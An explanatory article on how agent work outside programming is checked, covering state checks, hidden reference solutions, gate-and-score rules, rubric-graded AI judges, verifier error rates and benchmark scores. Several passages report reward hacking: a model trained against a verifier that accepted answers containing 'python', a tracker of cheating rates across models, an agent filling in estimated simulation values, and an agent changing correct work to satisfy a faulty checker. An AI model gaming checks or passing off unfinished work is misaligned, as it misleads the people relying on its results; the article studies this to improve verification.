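# How agentic tasks outside programming are checked: automatic verifiers and human acceptance

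## Two ways to decide that an agent's task is done

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in several steps with tools such as files, a web browser or office applications. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how people already hand agents work in programming, office administration, business operations and scientific research. Whoever hands over the work has to decide whether the result is good enough. In programming, a developer can often run a set of tests on the new code and have an answer within minutes. A sales report, a song or a poster comes with no such test. For work like this, the two main options are to prepare an automatic check and run it on the finished result, or to have a person work alongside the agent and decide when to accept the result.

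### One presentation, two procedures

An agent might be asked to make a quarterly sales presentation. In the automatic version, it gets one complete request, a workbook with the quarter's sales and the company's slide template. It must produce ten slides that show revenue by region, compare it with the previous quarter and explain the largest change. Nobody answers questions or comments on drafts. When the agent stops, a program opens the file, counts the slides and compares the revenue figures with figures that an expert worked out beforehand. A language model then judges whether the explanation of the largest change follows from the data. These checks produce a score. A task that is scored after one request, with no further human input, is called a single-instruction task.

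In the other version, a sales manager asks an agent something like "can you put together the Q3 deck?" The first draft shows that sales in the north fell, so the manager asks for a slide on the north, then remembers that the board will see the deck, not the sales team, and has the agent cut half the slides. One figure is wrong because somebody booked a large contract in the wrong month, which the workbook does not show. The fourth draft looks right, and the manager sends it off. In interactive use like this, a person sees intermediate output, gives feedback and decides whether to accept the result. Nobody could have written down the standard for the fourth draft at the start, because the manager arrived at it by looking at the first three.

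### Environment, task, verifier, reward

The terms used in automatic checking come largely from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and its developers strengthen whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. For the presentation, the actions include opening the workbook and editing a slide, and the surroundings are the files and the slide application. They define a task as a prompt plus a grader, which determines how far the model met the objective. One copy of an office application can support hundreds of tasks.

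The grader is usually a verifier, an automatic procedure that takes the agent's result and returns a pass, a fail or a score. It often examines a deliverable, the finished file or set of files that the task asks for. It may compare the deliverable with a reference solution, a known good result usually made by an expert. When developers use the score to adjust the model, the score is called the reward. Xu and colleagues use the word "verification" more broadly, to include checks by programs, AI models and people, both during the work and after it. By that definition the sales manager also verifies the work, but is not a verifier in the narrower sense of an automatic procedure.

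ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an autumn 2026 account of the companies that sell training data, describes how a developer that wants its model to make better slide decks can order a clone of PowerPoint from a vendor. The vendor may hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each deck. The model's early decks are poor, but they improve over many scored attempts.

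Automatic checking matters so much because of this repetition. Training needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, because if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, there is no way to tell which approach works better. Some of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a laboratory trains on 1,000 presentation tasks with 64 attempts at each, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 64,000 decks would need more than 10,000 hours. A program can check them as fast as the laboratory's computing budget allows. Automatic checks also make measurement more consistent, since a laboratory can put two models through an identical check and repeat it next year, whereas the manager's judgment may change within days.

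### When the check is wrong

A check can go wrong in two directions.

| | The work is good enough | The work is not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The check fails it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A verifier that compares only the revenue totals will falsely accept a deck that gives the wrong region as the cause of the fall in sales. False acceptances typically come from proxy measures, which are easy to compute and stand in for the quality that matters. A verifier that looks for "4,200,000" may falsely reject a deck that gives the same amount as "4.2 million".

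For training, the two errors combine in a simple way as long as they are random. Write *a* for the share of bad work that the check passes and *r* for the share of good work that it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that random errors scale the learning signal by

J = 1 − *a* − *r*.

A check that passes 10% of bad decks and fails 20% of good ones has J = 0.7, the 80% of good decks it passes minus the 10% of bad ones. The model learns more slowly from it than it would from a perfect check. At J = 0, the check passes good and bad work equally often, so the model learns nothing from it. When J is below zero, the check passes bad work more often than good work, and training makes the model worse.

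Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training against this verifier cut the model's rate of correct first attempts from 85.6% to 0.6%. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that the score rises without the work getting done. Most of the evidence in the survey comes from mathematics and code, so the exact figures may not carry over to slides, but the same mechanism applies. If a slide verifier rewards the presence of a chart, for example, a model could learn to add charts whether or not they are useful.

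People make both errors as well. The manager may approve a wrong total or send back a good deck. However, the columns of the table assume that somebody can tell, independently of the check, whether the work is good enough. That is possible for a revenue total, but when the choice is between five slides and ten, the manager's approval is a large part of what "good enough" means, so it is hard to say what a mistaken approval would be.

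### What makes a task easy to check

Some work is much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which anyone can check at a glance once it is finished. Other work is harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do the same for a program. The expert's revenue figures serve the same purpose for the presentation.

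Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law rests on five properties, which give quite different results for two parts of the same deck.

| Wei's property | Revenue figures on the slides | The deck as a presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, if the workbook is correct | No, two sales directors may want different decks |
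| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Not for a careful human reader |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Only if an AI model does the judging |
| Low noise: the verdict follows quality closely | Mostly, apart from differences of format | Doubtful |
| Continuous reward: solutions fall into an order from worse to better | Yes, by the share of correct figures | In part, since reviewers may agree on which of two decks is better |

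Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view by considering whether an AI system can practise a task. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he names three conditions. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that some automatic process can score each one. The single-instruction presentation easily meets the first two, since a fresh copy of the workbook and template is easy to make. An automatic process can score its figures, but can only partly score the rest. The manager's session does badly on all three conditions. Even if the files are restored, the manager has already seen the first draft and will ask for different things the second time.

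Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks that could have counted against the law, and they provide little evidence of how slowly AI improves at such tasks. Wei's phrase "proportional to" is best taken loosely.

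Karpathy's position has moved somewhat. *Verifiability* (2025) put creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag behind. By the following spring, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) held that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of AI judges might give reasonable results for writing. Karpathy also added that models become good at what laboratories choose to train, which depends on commercial value as well as ease of checking. A model may therefore make weak slide decks only because nobody has yet bought enough slide tasks to train it on.

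### Checkable, automatable, settled in advance

Discussions of verifiability often conflate several separate questions. One is whether anybody can check the work at all. The revenue total can be checked, but it is much harder to check whether the deck persuaded the board, even after the meeting, because the board may have made up its mind beforehand. Sean Cai raises the same issue in a talk on the market for training data, published as AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), when he asks of each profession, as an investor might, whether its practitioners agree on what counts as correct.

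A person can sometimes check a result that a program cannot. For example, a sales director can check an explanation of why sales in the north fell by calling the regional manager, but a verifier with access only to the workbook cannot check it. AI judges allow programs to score more kinds of work, but those scores are not necessarily correct.

It also matters whether the goal exists before the work starts. Almost every request the manager made was easy to check once they had made it. A short program could check whether the deck has a slide on the north or whether the agent cut half the slides. But nobody had the list of requests at nine in the morning. Often, the lack of a goal at the start is the only thing that keeps interactive use from being a single-instruction task, so better verifiers alone do not make it one.

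Xu and colleagues offer two terms that are close to this distinction but don't match it exactly. Work persistence concerns whether the agent's responsibility ends at delivery or continues through approval, feedback and later events. Work openness concerns how much of the relevant information and rules is specified beforehand and how much the agent must discover. An agent may search unfamiliar folders all day for one fixed number, in which case the work is open but the goal is settled. An invoice may need four approvals, which makes the work persistent, without anyone changing what a correct invoice is. The manager's session continues after the first delivery, and its goal also changes.

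A benchmark's designers can settle the goal artificially by writing everything down, but the task then becomes easier to score partly because they have already done some of the work. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) point to a task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, that asks for a travel itinerary in a prompt of more than 1,000 words. A person would sooner make the itinerary than write such a request. They think the hard part of the job is collecting the details from emails, messages and websites, and the prompt supplies those details.

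### What laboratories were buying

Spending shows where developers think automatic checks will work outside programming. In early 2026 Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at companies that build environments and at newer and leading AI laboratories. Code was still a major source of demand, but the growth was in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table, making slides from a brief and updating customer records. Their examples of environments include a copy of Airbnb, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, where it must work out companies' growth rates.

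Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Prices of $20,000 were rare and were for complex software engineering. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a simple website replica at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a product like Slack could reach $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five. Barber and Denain cite one estimate that the computing spent on each task in training costs about $2,400, so a cheap task with a bad grader wastes more money than it saves. Interviewees said they cared most about resistance to reward hacking. The sample is small and many of the interviewees sell environments, so their forecasts of demand deserve some skepticism. Their prices are more credible because buyers and sellers gave similar ranges.

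By July 2026, Kan and colleagues were reporting that laboratories would pay more than $5,000 for one decent coding task, and that most verifiers had become rubrics because office work is largely subjective. In November, Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test AI models, raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Despite the spending, it is still unsettled whether the tasks resemble real work. Cai objects to a routine in which a supplier has experts invent tasks, keeps those on which the model disagrees with the experts, sells them as a hard benchmark and then sells the data that raises scores on it.

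Barber and Denain also found growing interest in environments with several turns between agent and user, while benchmarks typically used a single turn. Recordings of people at work could supply such tasks. Kan and colleagues argue that recordings yield more realistic requests than experts invent, and that with thousands of recordings of the same job in different settings, an AI model can draft the rubric for a person to review and weight. For the sales presentation, recordings would help a good deal in showing what managers tend to ask for. They would not include the manager's reply to a draft that no one in them saw, so in a training environment with several turns, a person or a language model playing the manager would have to provide it.

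## Checks that a program runs on the finished work

The cheapest automatic checks require no judgment of quality during scoring. Someone decides beforehand what a correct result contains, and a program looks for it after the agent stops. A state check inspects the files, databases or application settings the agent leaves behind. If the task requires a deliverable, the program can also compare it with a reference solution. Both methods follow the same four steps: set the starting state, run the agent, freeze the result and run a scoring script.

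### From starting state to verdict

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent updates a community garden's records in Linear, a web application for tracking work. The agent must create a new record with a given title and description. It must also assign plot A7 to Ines and mark it active, assign plot B3 to Rashida and leave its status unchanged, and mark plot C1 dormant with nobody assigned.

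Before the agent starts, the testing software loads a saved copy of the workspace, so everything in it is known, including that plot B3 is active. The agent then gets the instruction and works until it stops. The software saves the workspace again, and later changes can't affect the verdict. The scoring script reads both copies. For plot B3, it checks that the assignee in the second copy is Rashida and that the status is the same in both copies. The agent passes if these and all the other conditions hold.

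The script checks the final records, not the steps that led to them. An agent can start with C1, make a mistake, correct it and still pass, which is fair, since the gardeners only care about the result. But the script also misses changes to any record its author didn't think to check. If it reads only the four records in the instruction, an agent that also deletes plot D2 still passes.

WebArena (2023) and OSWorld (2024) established this kind of test for agents that use a browser or a desktop computer. According to Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), WebArena has about 800 tasks on six web applications, OSWorld has about 400 in desktop applications, and these tasks take minutes. OSWorld 2.0 instead has 108 long workflows. The best OSWorld 2.0 result on Snorkel AI's leaderboard page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which also shows results from other benchmarks, is from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which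 completed 44% of the workflows within 500 steps. So current agents still fail many state checks when the tasks are long enough.

### Hidden references for 55 fields of work

State checks suit work that ends in a changed record. Much professional work ends in a new file, and the script then needs something to compare it with. Agents' Last Exam, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, is the broadest attempt to check such work by program. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, including finance, radiology, manufacturing and visual effects. An instance is one runnable case, so a single machining procedure with 18 workpieces counts as 18. In June, 323 instances had not yet gone through quality control. Sun and colleagues published 150 and kept the rest private so that developers could not train their models on them.

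Each task comes from a project that an expert had already finished, usually after days or weeks of work. The expert supplies the input files, the name of the software, a description of the deliverable and a proposal for scoring it. Engineers turn this into a task that runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). A committee of experts then checks that the reference solution is correct and that the limits in the scoring script are neither impossibly narrow nor too generous.

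The virtual machine has four folders. The agent reads its materials from one, finds the applications in another and may write only to a third, the output folder. The fourth holds the reference solution, and the agent cannot open it. The agent has at most five hours, after which the script scores whatever is in the output folder.

How the script compares the two depends on what the agent delivers.

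| Deliverable | Comparison with the reference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | Exact match | The solution to a security puzzle |
| A table or record | Each value must fall within a tolerance | Figures extracted from a company's annual report |
| A three-dimensional shape | Distance between the two surfaces | A machined part |
| An interactive system | Its state after a fixed series of inputs | A building energy simulation |
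| A program | Its results on data that the agent has not had | A data-processing pipeline |

In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate how molten plastic fills a mold, using the engineering package Moldex3D, and report the pressures, forces and times that the software calculated. It opened the right project and set up the process, but filled in some of the values with estimates instead of waiting for the simulation's results. A manager skimming the file might well have accepted it. The script compared each number with a hidden reference from an expert's run, allowing a difference of 1%, and the task score came to 0.48.

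Sun and colleagues counted the scoring methods in the benchmark's public tasks and found that code alone scored 93.2% of the workflows. The other 6.8%, mostly images and video, use an AI judge that answers narrow yes-or-no questions. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, is therefore nearly right when it advertises the graders as deterministic, meaning that the same file always gets the same score, with no AI judge. Sun and colleagues reject any task that could be checked only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. They argue that judge models change between releases, which could change the ranking without anyone noticing, and that such a question is too general to distinguish nearly correct work from correct work. Anybody with the saved files can also rerun a coded check at no cost.

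### When one mistake sets the score to zero

Most of the scoring scripts follow a rule that Sun and colleagues call gate-and-score. The script first tests a condition that the work must meet, such as whether the file opens. If the work fails, it scores zero. If it passes, the script then measures its quality.

In the machining task, the agent plans the path along which a milling machine's cutting tool moves through a block of material. The script simulates the cut. If the tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is zero. Otherwise the script takes 10,000 points on the simulated surface and measures how far they are from the reference surface. Write *f*(*d*) for the share of points within *d* millimeters. The score is

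0.70 × *f*(0.3) + 0.30 × *f*(2.0).

Three invented toolpaths show how the rule works.

| Toolpath | Collision | Points within 0.3 mm | Points within 2 mm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 9,000 | 9,800 | 0.924 |
| B | No | 6,000 | 9,800 | 0.714 |
| C | Yes | 9,900 | 10,000 | 0 |

Toolpath A scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.924. B has as many points within 2 mm as A but loses 0.21 because fewer of them are very close. C follows the reference surface best and would have scored 0.993 without the collision.

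A machinist would probably agree with giving a collision zero, since it can ruin the part and break the tool. The rule also stops an agent from earning credit for a shape that looks right but can't be cut safely. The formula leaves out other things a workshop cares about, such as cutting time. Even A does not count as a full pass, which requires every point to lie within 0.3 mm.

Gates are harder to defend where partial work has some value. In another task, the agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printable score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes as data) and a screenshot. The script grades the music only if all three files exist. Pitch and rhythm then count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the layout for 10% each. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file, but the script could not confirm the other two, so the agent received zero. That is reasonable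 for a conductor who needs printed music, but the zero doesn't show whether the agent got the notes right, because the script never compared them.

### Scores since June

Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that agents could already partly do, Full-Spectrum has 55 that cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. A few tasks belong to two tiers. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, running in the company's agent software, Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best result for the same set of tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the archived leaderboard for this first version.

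| Tier | GPT-5.5, full passes | GPT-5.5, average score | Claude Opus 5.5, full passes | Claude Opus 5.5, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% | 64.7% | 53.7% | 83.9% |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% | 36.0% | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 33.9% |

Across all tasks, full passes rose from 24.0% to 38.2%. The 15.8% on the hardest tier represents six tasks out of 38, so one task changes the figure by 2.6 points. Some of the gain could come from later models having been trained on the public tasks, but the table doesn't show how much.

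An average score of 83.9% is encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving. A client would care more about the 53.7%, because almost half of the deliverables still had faults, which take time to find.

Because the same script scores every agent, their costs are also easy to compare. GPT-5.5's result in June cost about $570 in model fees. The small model GPT-6 Luna scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, at 25.0% on the archived leaderboard, for an estimated $21.

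Version 1.1 of the benchmark has 122 public tasks and no tiers. The latest leaders, according to Snorkel AI, are GPT-6.2 Astra with 47.5% full passes, Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. First and third place are about one task apart. The top score rose from 38% on the old version to 47% on the new one, but the rise can't all be credited to better models, because the two strongest models on the old version also improved. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38.2% to 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 34.2% to 42.6%. Some weaker models did not improve, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at about 30%. The new set may be somewhat easier, but apparently only for the stronger models.

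### How often the scoring programs are wrong

All these percentages depend on the scripts being right. An expert committee's review makes that more likely, but it doesn't measure how often a finished script is wrong. Ning and colleagues measured this in a less favorable case, where two language models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, Flash and Pro, wrote the programs that did the checking. The 97 tasks use copies of Linear, the chat service Slack, the file-storage service Box and a calendar. Ning and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with their own reference rules. They also had GPT-6 Astra judge 195 results without access to those rules. It reached a verdict on 192 and agreed with the rules on 191, so the rules look sound.

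In one test, Ning and colleagues used programs written by Flash to check 36 good results and 99 bad ones. Most or all of the bad ones were good results that they had deliberately spoiled. They also had Flash itself judge the results, with access to the same data as the programs.

| | Bad results accepted | Good results accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 3.5% | 77.8% | 0.74 |
| AI judge | 31.7% | 98.6% | 0.67 |

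The last column gives *J*, defined in the first section as the share of good work that passes minus the share of bad work that passes. The program is slightly better on that measure. However, the formula assumes that errors are random, and these errors are not. A program tends to fail good work when the agent has met the request in a legitimate way that the program's author did not foresee, and it will fail that solution every time. An agent trained against such a program would learn to avoid good solutions.

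The program is not always more accurate than an AI judge. Ning and colleagues tested both on results as agents had naturally left them, averaging the share of good results that passed and the share of bad results that failed. The judge scored 99.0% and the program 92.1%. Deliberately spoiled work is harder to catch than most ordinary failures, so the better choice depends on which kind of failure one expects. The program was much faster, taking 0.58 seconds for a typical check, against 20.69 for the judge. After roughly a dozen checks, the savings covered the cost of having a model write the program.

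The garden task had a subtler fault. One of its checking programs was written while plot B3 was active, and it required the status "Active". Ning and colleagues then changed the starting data so that the plot was dormant. The instruction still said to keep the status, so the right answer was now "Dormant". The program failed agents that kept the plot dormant and passed a result that had switched it back to active. Another program for the same task looked up the plot's starting status and still worked correctly.

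This fault was fairly rare. Of 192 programs, 172 judged every test result correctly on the data the models wrote them for, and 164 did so after a change like the one to plot B3. Having the model write a new program for the changed data improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for Flash and 5.0 for Pro, but neither improvement was statistically clear.

A few bad programs can still do a lot of damage if an agent acts on their verdicts. Ning and colleagues tested this with 44 pairings of a program and an agent's run. They ran each pairing twice, starting once from the agent's half-done work and once from its finished work. If the program did not approve the work, the agent was told only that it was not accepted and got up to two more attempts. Of the 33 pairings whose program had made no errors in earlier tests on the same starting data, 32 ended with correct work both times. Of the 11 whose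 program had made at least one error, only one did.

In one of the bad cases, the agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the work because it checked for an old team's identifier. After this false rejection, the agent moved two issues to the old team, which made the work wrong, and the program accepted it.

Ning and colleagues also tried skipping the verdict and asking the agent to continue with the original request while preserving what it had already done. When the work was half done at the start, this gave a correct result in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 33 when the program gave a verdict. The comparison slightly understates how well a program could do, since a useful rejection would explain what was wrong. Still, it is a good reason to test a checking program before letting it send an agent back to work.

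Human-written benchmarks also have faults. In a 2025 study of flaws in agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues reported that agents could get credit for doing nothing. This could happen, for example, when a customer asks for a refund that the company's rules forbid. The correct final state is an unchanged database, which is also what an agent that does nothing leaves. A state check cannot distinguish a correct refusal from inaction unless it also examines the reply to the customer. Benchmark designers can find such tasks by running an agent that does nothing and checking its scores. Agents' Last Exam is less exposed to this problem because its tasks require new files and an empty output folder scores zero.

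### Agents that satisfy the check without doing the task

When an agent that does nothing gets credit, it does so by accident. Undeserved credit becomes much more common when training leads to reward hacking. Hidden references and gates make reward hacking harder, but no designer can foresee every way to pass a check without doing the work.

Models differ widely in how often they exploit such gaps. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of cheating across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 4.1%. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities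 to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate adds up.

Gray Swan's cheating rates are useful for deciding how much extra checking a model's score on Agents' Last Exam needs. If two models both pass half of the tasks and one cheats far more readily, it makes sense to open more of that model's files by hand before trusting its score. Subtracting the rates from the score would be wrong, because Gray Swan's scenarios are designed to measure cheating.

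### Reproducing a game and designing one

Even a script that never errs can only check tasks that have an objective target. In their instructions to contributors, Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" (an RPG is a role-playing game) as an example of a task to reject because it has no such target. Their acceptable version asks the agent to reproduce an existing game, mota.exe, with the program RPG Maker XP. A script could then give both games the same series of player inputs and compare the map, the characters' attributes and the events.

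Even this was hard to do in code, so an AI model scores the finished task by looking at images from both games and answering questions such as whether the map layout is the same. The score is the share of favorable answers. The benchmark uses this task as its example of a checkable one, but it is among the 6.8% that need an AI judge.

Asking an agent to reproduce a game instead of designing one makes the work checkable because it removes most of the choices. A game designer has to decide how strong the first monster should be, when the player should find a better sword, and whether the third floor is dull enough to cut. The makers of mota.exe made those decisions long ago. An agent reproducing the game has to notice what they decided and rebuild it accurately in unfamiliar software. This is difficult and sometimes worth paying for, such as when a studio moves an old game to a new engine.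 But the agent would lose points for improving the design, for example by removing a boring corridor.

The same thing happened in a visual-effects task where the agent had to cut a bird out of green-screen footage, place it over a background and match a reference frame. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a plausible clip of a bird against the sky but scored zero because its composition didn't match the reference. That score is correct for the task as written. If a client had asked only for a bird in a nice sky, the clip might have been fine, but the script would have had no reference frame to compare it with.

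How much this matters depends on the field. In machining, the job is usually to match a design that somebody else made. Some tasks also test judgment. In one radiology task, two readers have marked a possible lung collapse in different places on each of nine chest X-rays, and the agent must choose the better marking for each. A script can score this because the hidden reference gives one right choice per image. A hidden reference works well for this kind of judgment, but badly when several answers would be good and the professional's skill lies in picking one that suits the client.

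Sun and colleagues hope that passing their exam will show that an agent is ready for sustained work in the profession. That is believable for machining or extracting financial figures, at least for the procedures in the test, but much less so for game design or film, because the selection of tasks has already removed a large part of what people in those jobs do. Covering 55 fields doesn't fix this, and some fields get very few tasks. In version 1.1, law has two of the 122 tasks and visual media has 11. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human experts to judge finished projects, so they can leave more of the choices to the agent, but an expert then has to spend time on every result.

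## Rubrics marked by an AI judge

A rubric can leave some of those choices to the agent without requiring an expert to look at every result. The expert writes the criteria once per task. An AI judge, a language model that acts as the verifier, then decides which criteria each new result meets.

### From an expert's opinion to a score

A sales director might say that a good quarterly presentation should "explain the quarter". Nobody can mark that consistently, so the director has to break it into statements that can be marked yes or no and weight them by importance. A short rubric might look like this, with an AI judge's marks for one presentation.

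| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for every region is within 1% of the workbook | 5 | Met |
| The deck compares every region with the previous quarter | 3 | Met |
| The deck names the region with the largest change and gives a cause that the data support | 5 | Unmet |
| The deck has ten slides in the company's template | 2 | Met |
| The deck contains a figure that has no basis in the workbook | −5 | Absent |

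The last line describes a fault, so its weight is negative. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit both for meeting a positive criterion and for avoiding a fault:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of the sizes of all weights).

The deck gets (5 + 3 + 2 + 5) / 20 = 0.75. Even an empty file would score 0.25, because it contains no invented figures. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by subtracting points for faults and giving none for their absence, with a minimum score of zero. Its main criteria weigh 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on how serious missing them would be.

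Rubrics for professional work are much longer. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a legal task with 57 criteria on nine issues scattered through the documents. Rubrics are longer still in BankerToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that take a junior investment banker about five hours each. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, sampled 24 of the benchmark's 100 tasks and found between 67 and 128 criteria in each, with a median of 104. Many of these criteria state the expected answer, for example that a figure must be within 5% of $102.1 billion, so a judge can mark them even if it could not do the valuation itself.

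Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes its judge's instructions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For its office-work benchmark, AA-Briefcase, the judge receives the task, one criterion and the content of the deliverable. It returns a pass or a fail with a short reason and is not allowed to give partial credit. Because it never receives the source files, it can check that a citation is present and specific but not that the cited document supports the claim.

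### Reading the log, the text or the files

A deliverable may be a workbook with a dozen linked sheets, and developers have found different ways to present such a file to a language model. Dücker and colleagues compared four programs that do this.

AutoRubric gives the AI judge only the agent's log, which records every command the agent ran and its output. If the log shows the agent writing 4,200,000 into a cell, the judge can confirm the figure. But the judge can't easily tell that the finished chart covers the slide's title, because no single command in the log shows the finished slide.

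Archipelago compares the files before and after the agent's work, extracts the contents of those that changed and shows them to the judge model. The judge therefore sees something closer to what a client would receive, but the extraction can lose formulas, layout and links between files. A total that the agent typed in may then look the same as one that the workbook calculates.

Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, in which the judge is also an agent. After the first agent stops, the judge gets a terminal, a file editor and a temporary copy of the workspace. It chooses which files to open for each criterion and can run code to recalculate a figure. It cannot change the work it is marking, and it gives its evidence with every verdict. The fourth program, Agent-as-a-Judge, also opens files but follows a fixed sequence of steps.

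### BankerVerifierBench

To test how accurately these judges mark, Dücker and colleagues, most of whom work at Handshake AI, built a dataset of reference marks called BankerVerifierBench. They took one attempt at each of the 24 banking tasks, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5, and had two practicing investment bankers independently mark all 2,464 criteria in the original files. A senior reviewer then settled disagreements and corrected mistakes.

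The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. In the final marks 66.3% of the criteria are met, and two people who ticked that share at random would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the bankers covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.82.

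This level of agreement is high for professional judgment, which suggests that the experts had written fairly clear criteria. It also limits how accurate we can expect a judge to be. Whenever the bankers disagreed, one of them differed from the final mark, so the average banker was wrong on at least 4% of the criteria.

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria into nine kinds of check. The table shows what share of the criteria each kind makes up and how often each judge got that kind wrong.

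| Kind of check | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a derived figure | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Inspect visual style and layout | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| Compare a stated figure with its source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
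| Trace a value across sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Check labels and headings | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Check disclosures and qualitative claims | 5.2% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Check dates and sequence | 5.0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| All criteria | 100% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 18.5% |

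AutoRubric does surprisingly well without opening the finished files, probably because agents build spreadsheets with code and the log it reads includes that code. Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files but still ranks last, so access to them is not enough for accurate judging. All four judges have trouble assessing visual style and tracing values between files, and a client would notice mistakes in either.

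### Why accuracy flatters a judge

Gandalf's overall error rate means an accuracy of 90.8%. A program that marked every criterion as met would be 66.3% accurate, but it would never find a fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore measure how well each judge finds unmet criteria.

Take a rubric with 104 criteria, of which 35 are truly unmet. A judge reports 30 as unmet and is right about 24 of them. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, 24/30 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the unmet criteria that it found, 24/35 = 0.69. F1 combines them so that a judge cannot do well on one by neglecting the other:

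F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.74.

The same judge has an accuracy of 84%. A program that marks everything as met has an F1 of zero, and one that marks everything as unmet gets 0.504 on the banking data. Gandalf and its closest rival on these tasks, Archipelago, compare as follows. The costs are the model fees for marking all 24 deliverables once.

| Model behind the judge | Gandalf, F1 | Gandalf, cost | Archipelago, F1 | Archipelago, cost |
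|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 | 0.742 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 | 0.765 | $144.64 |

Gandalf is cheaper than AutoRubric with both Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT models. The two are about equally accurate with Gemini 3 Flash, but Gandalf is clearly more accurate with the GPT models. Much of the saving comes from marking about half a rubric in one session, so the judge opens each file once instead of a hundred times. AutoRubric resends the whole log for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, this cost $189 for a single task, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the run.

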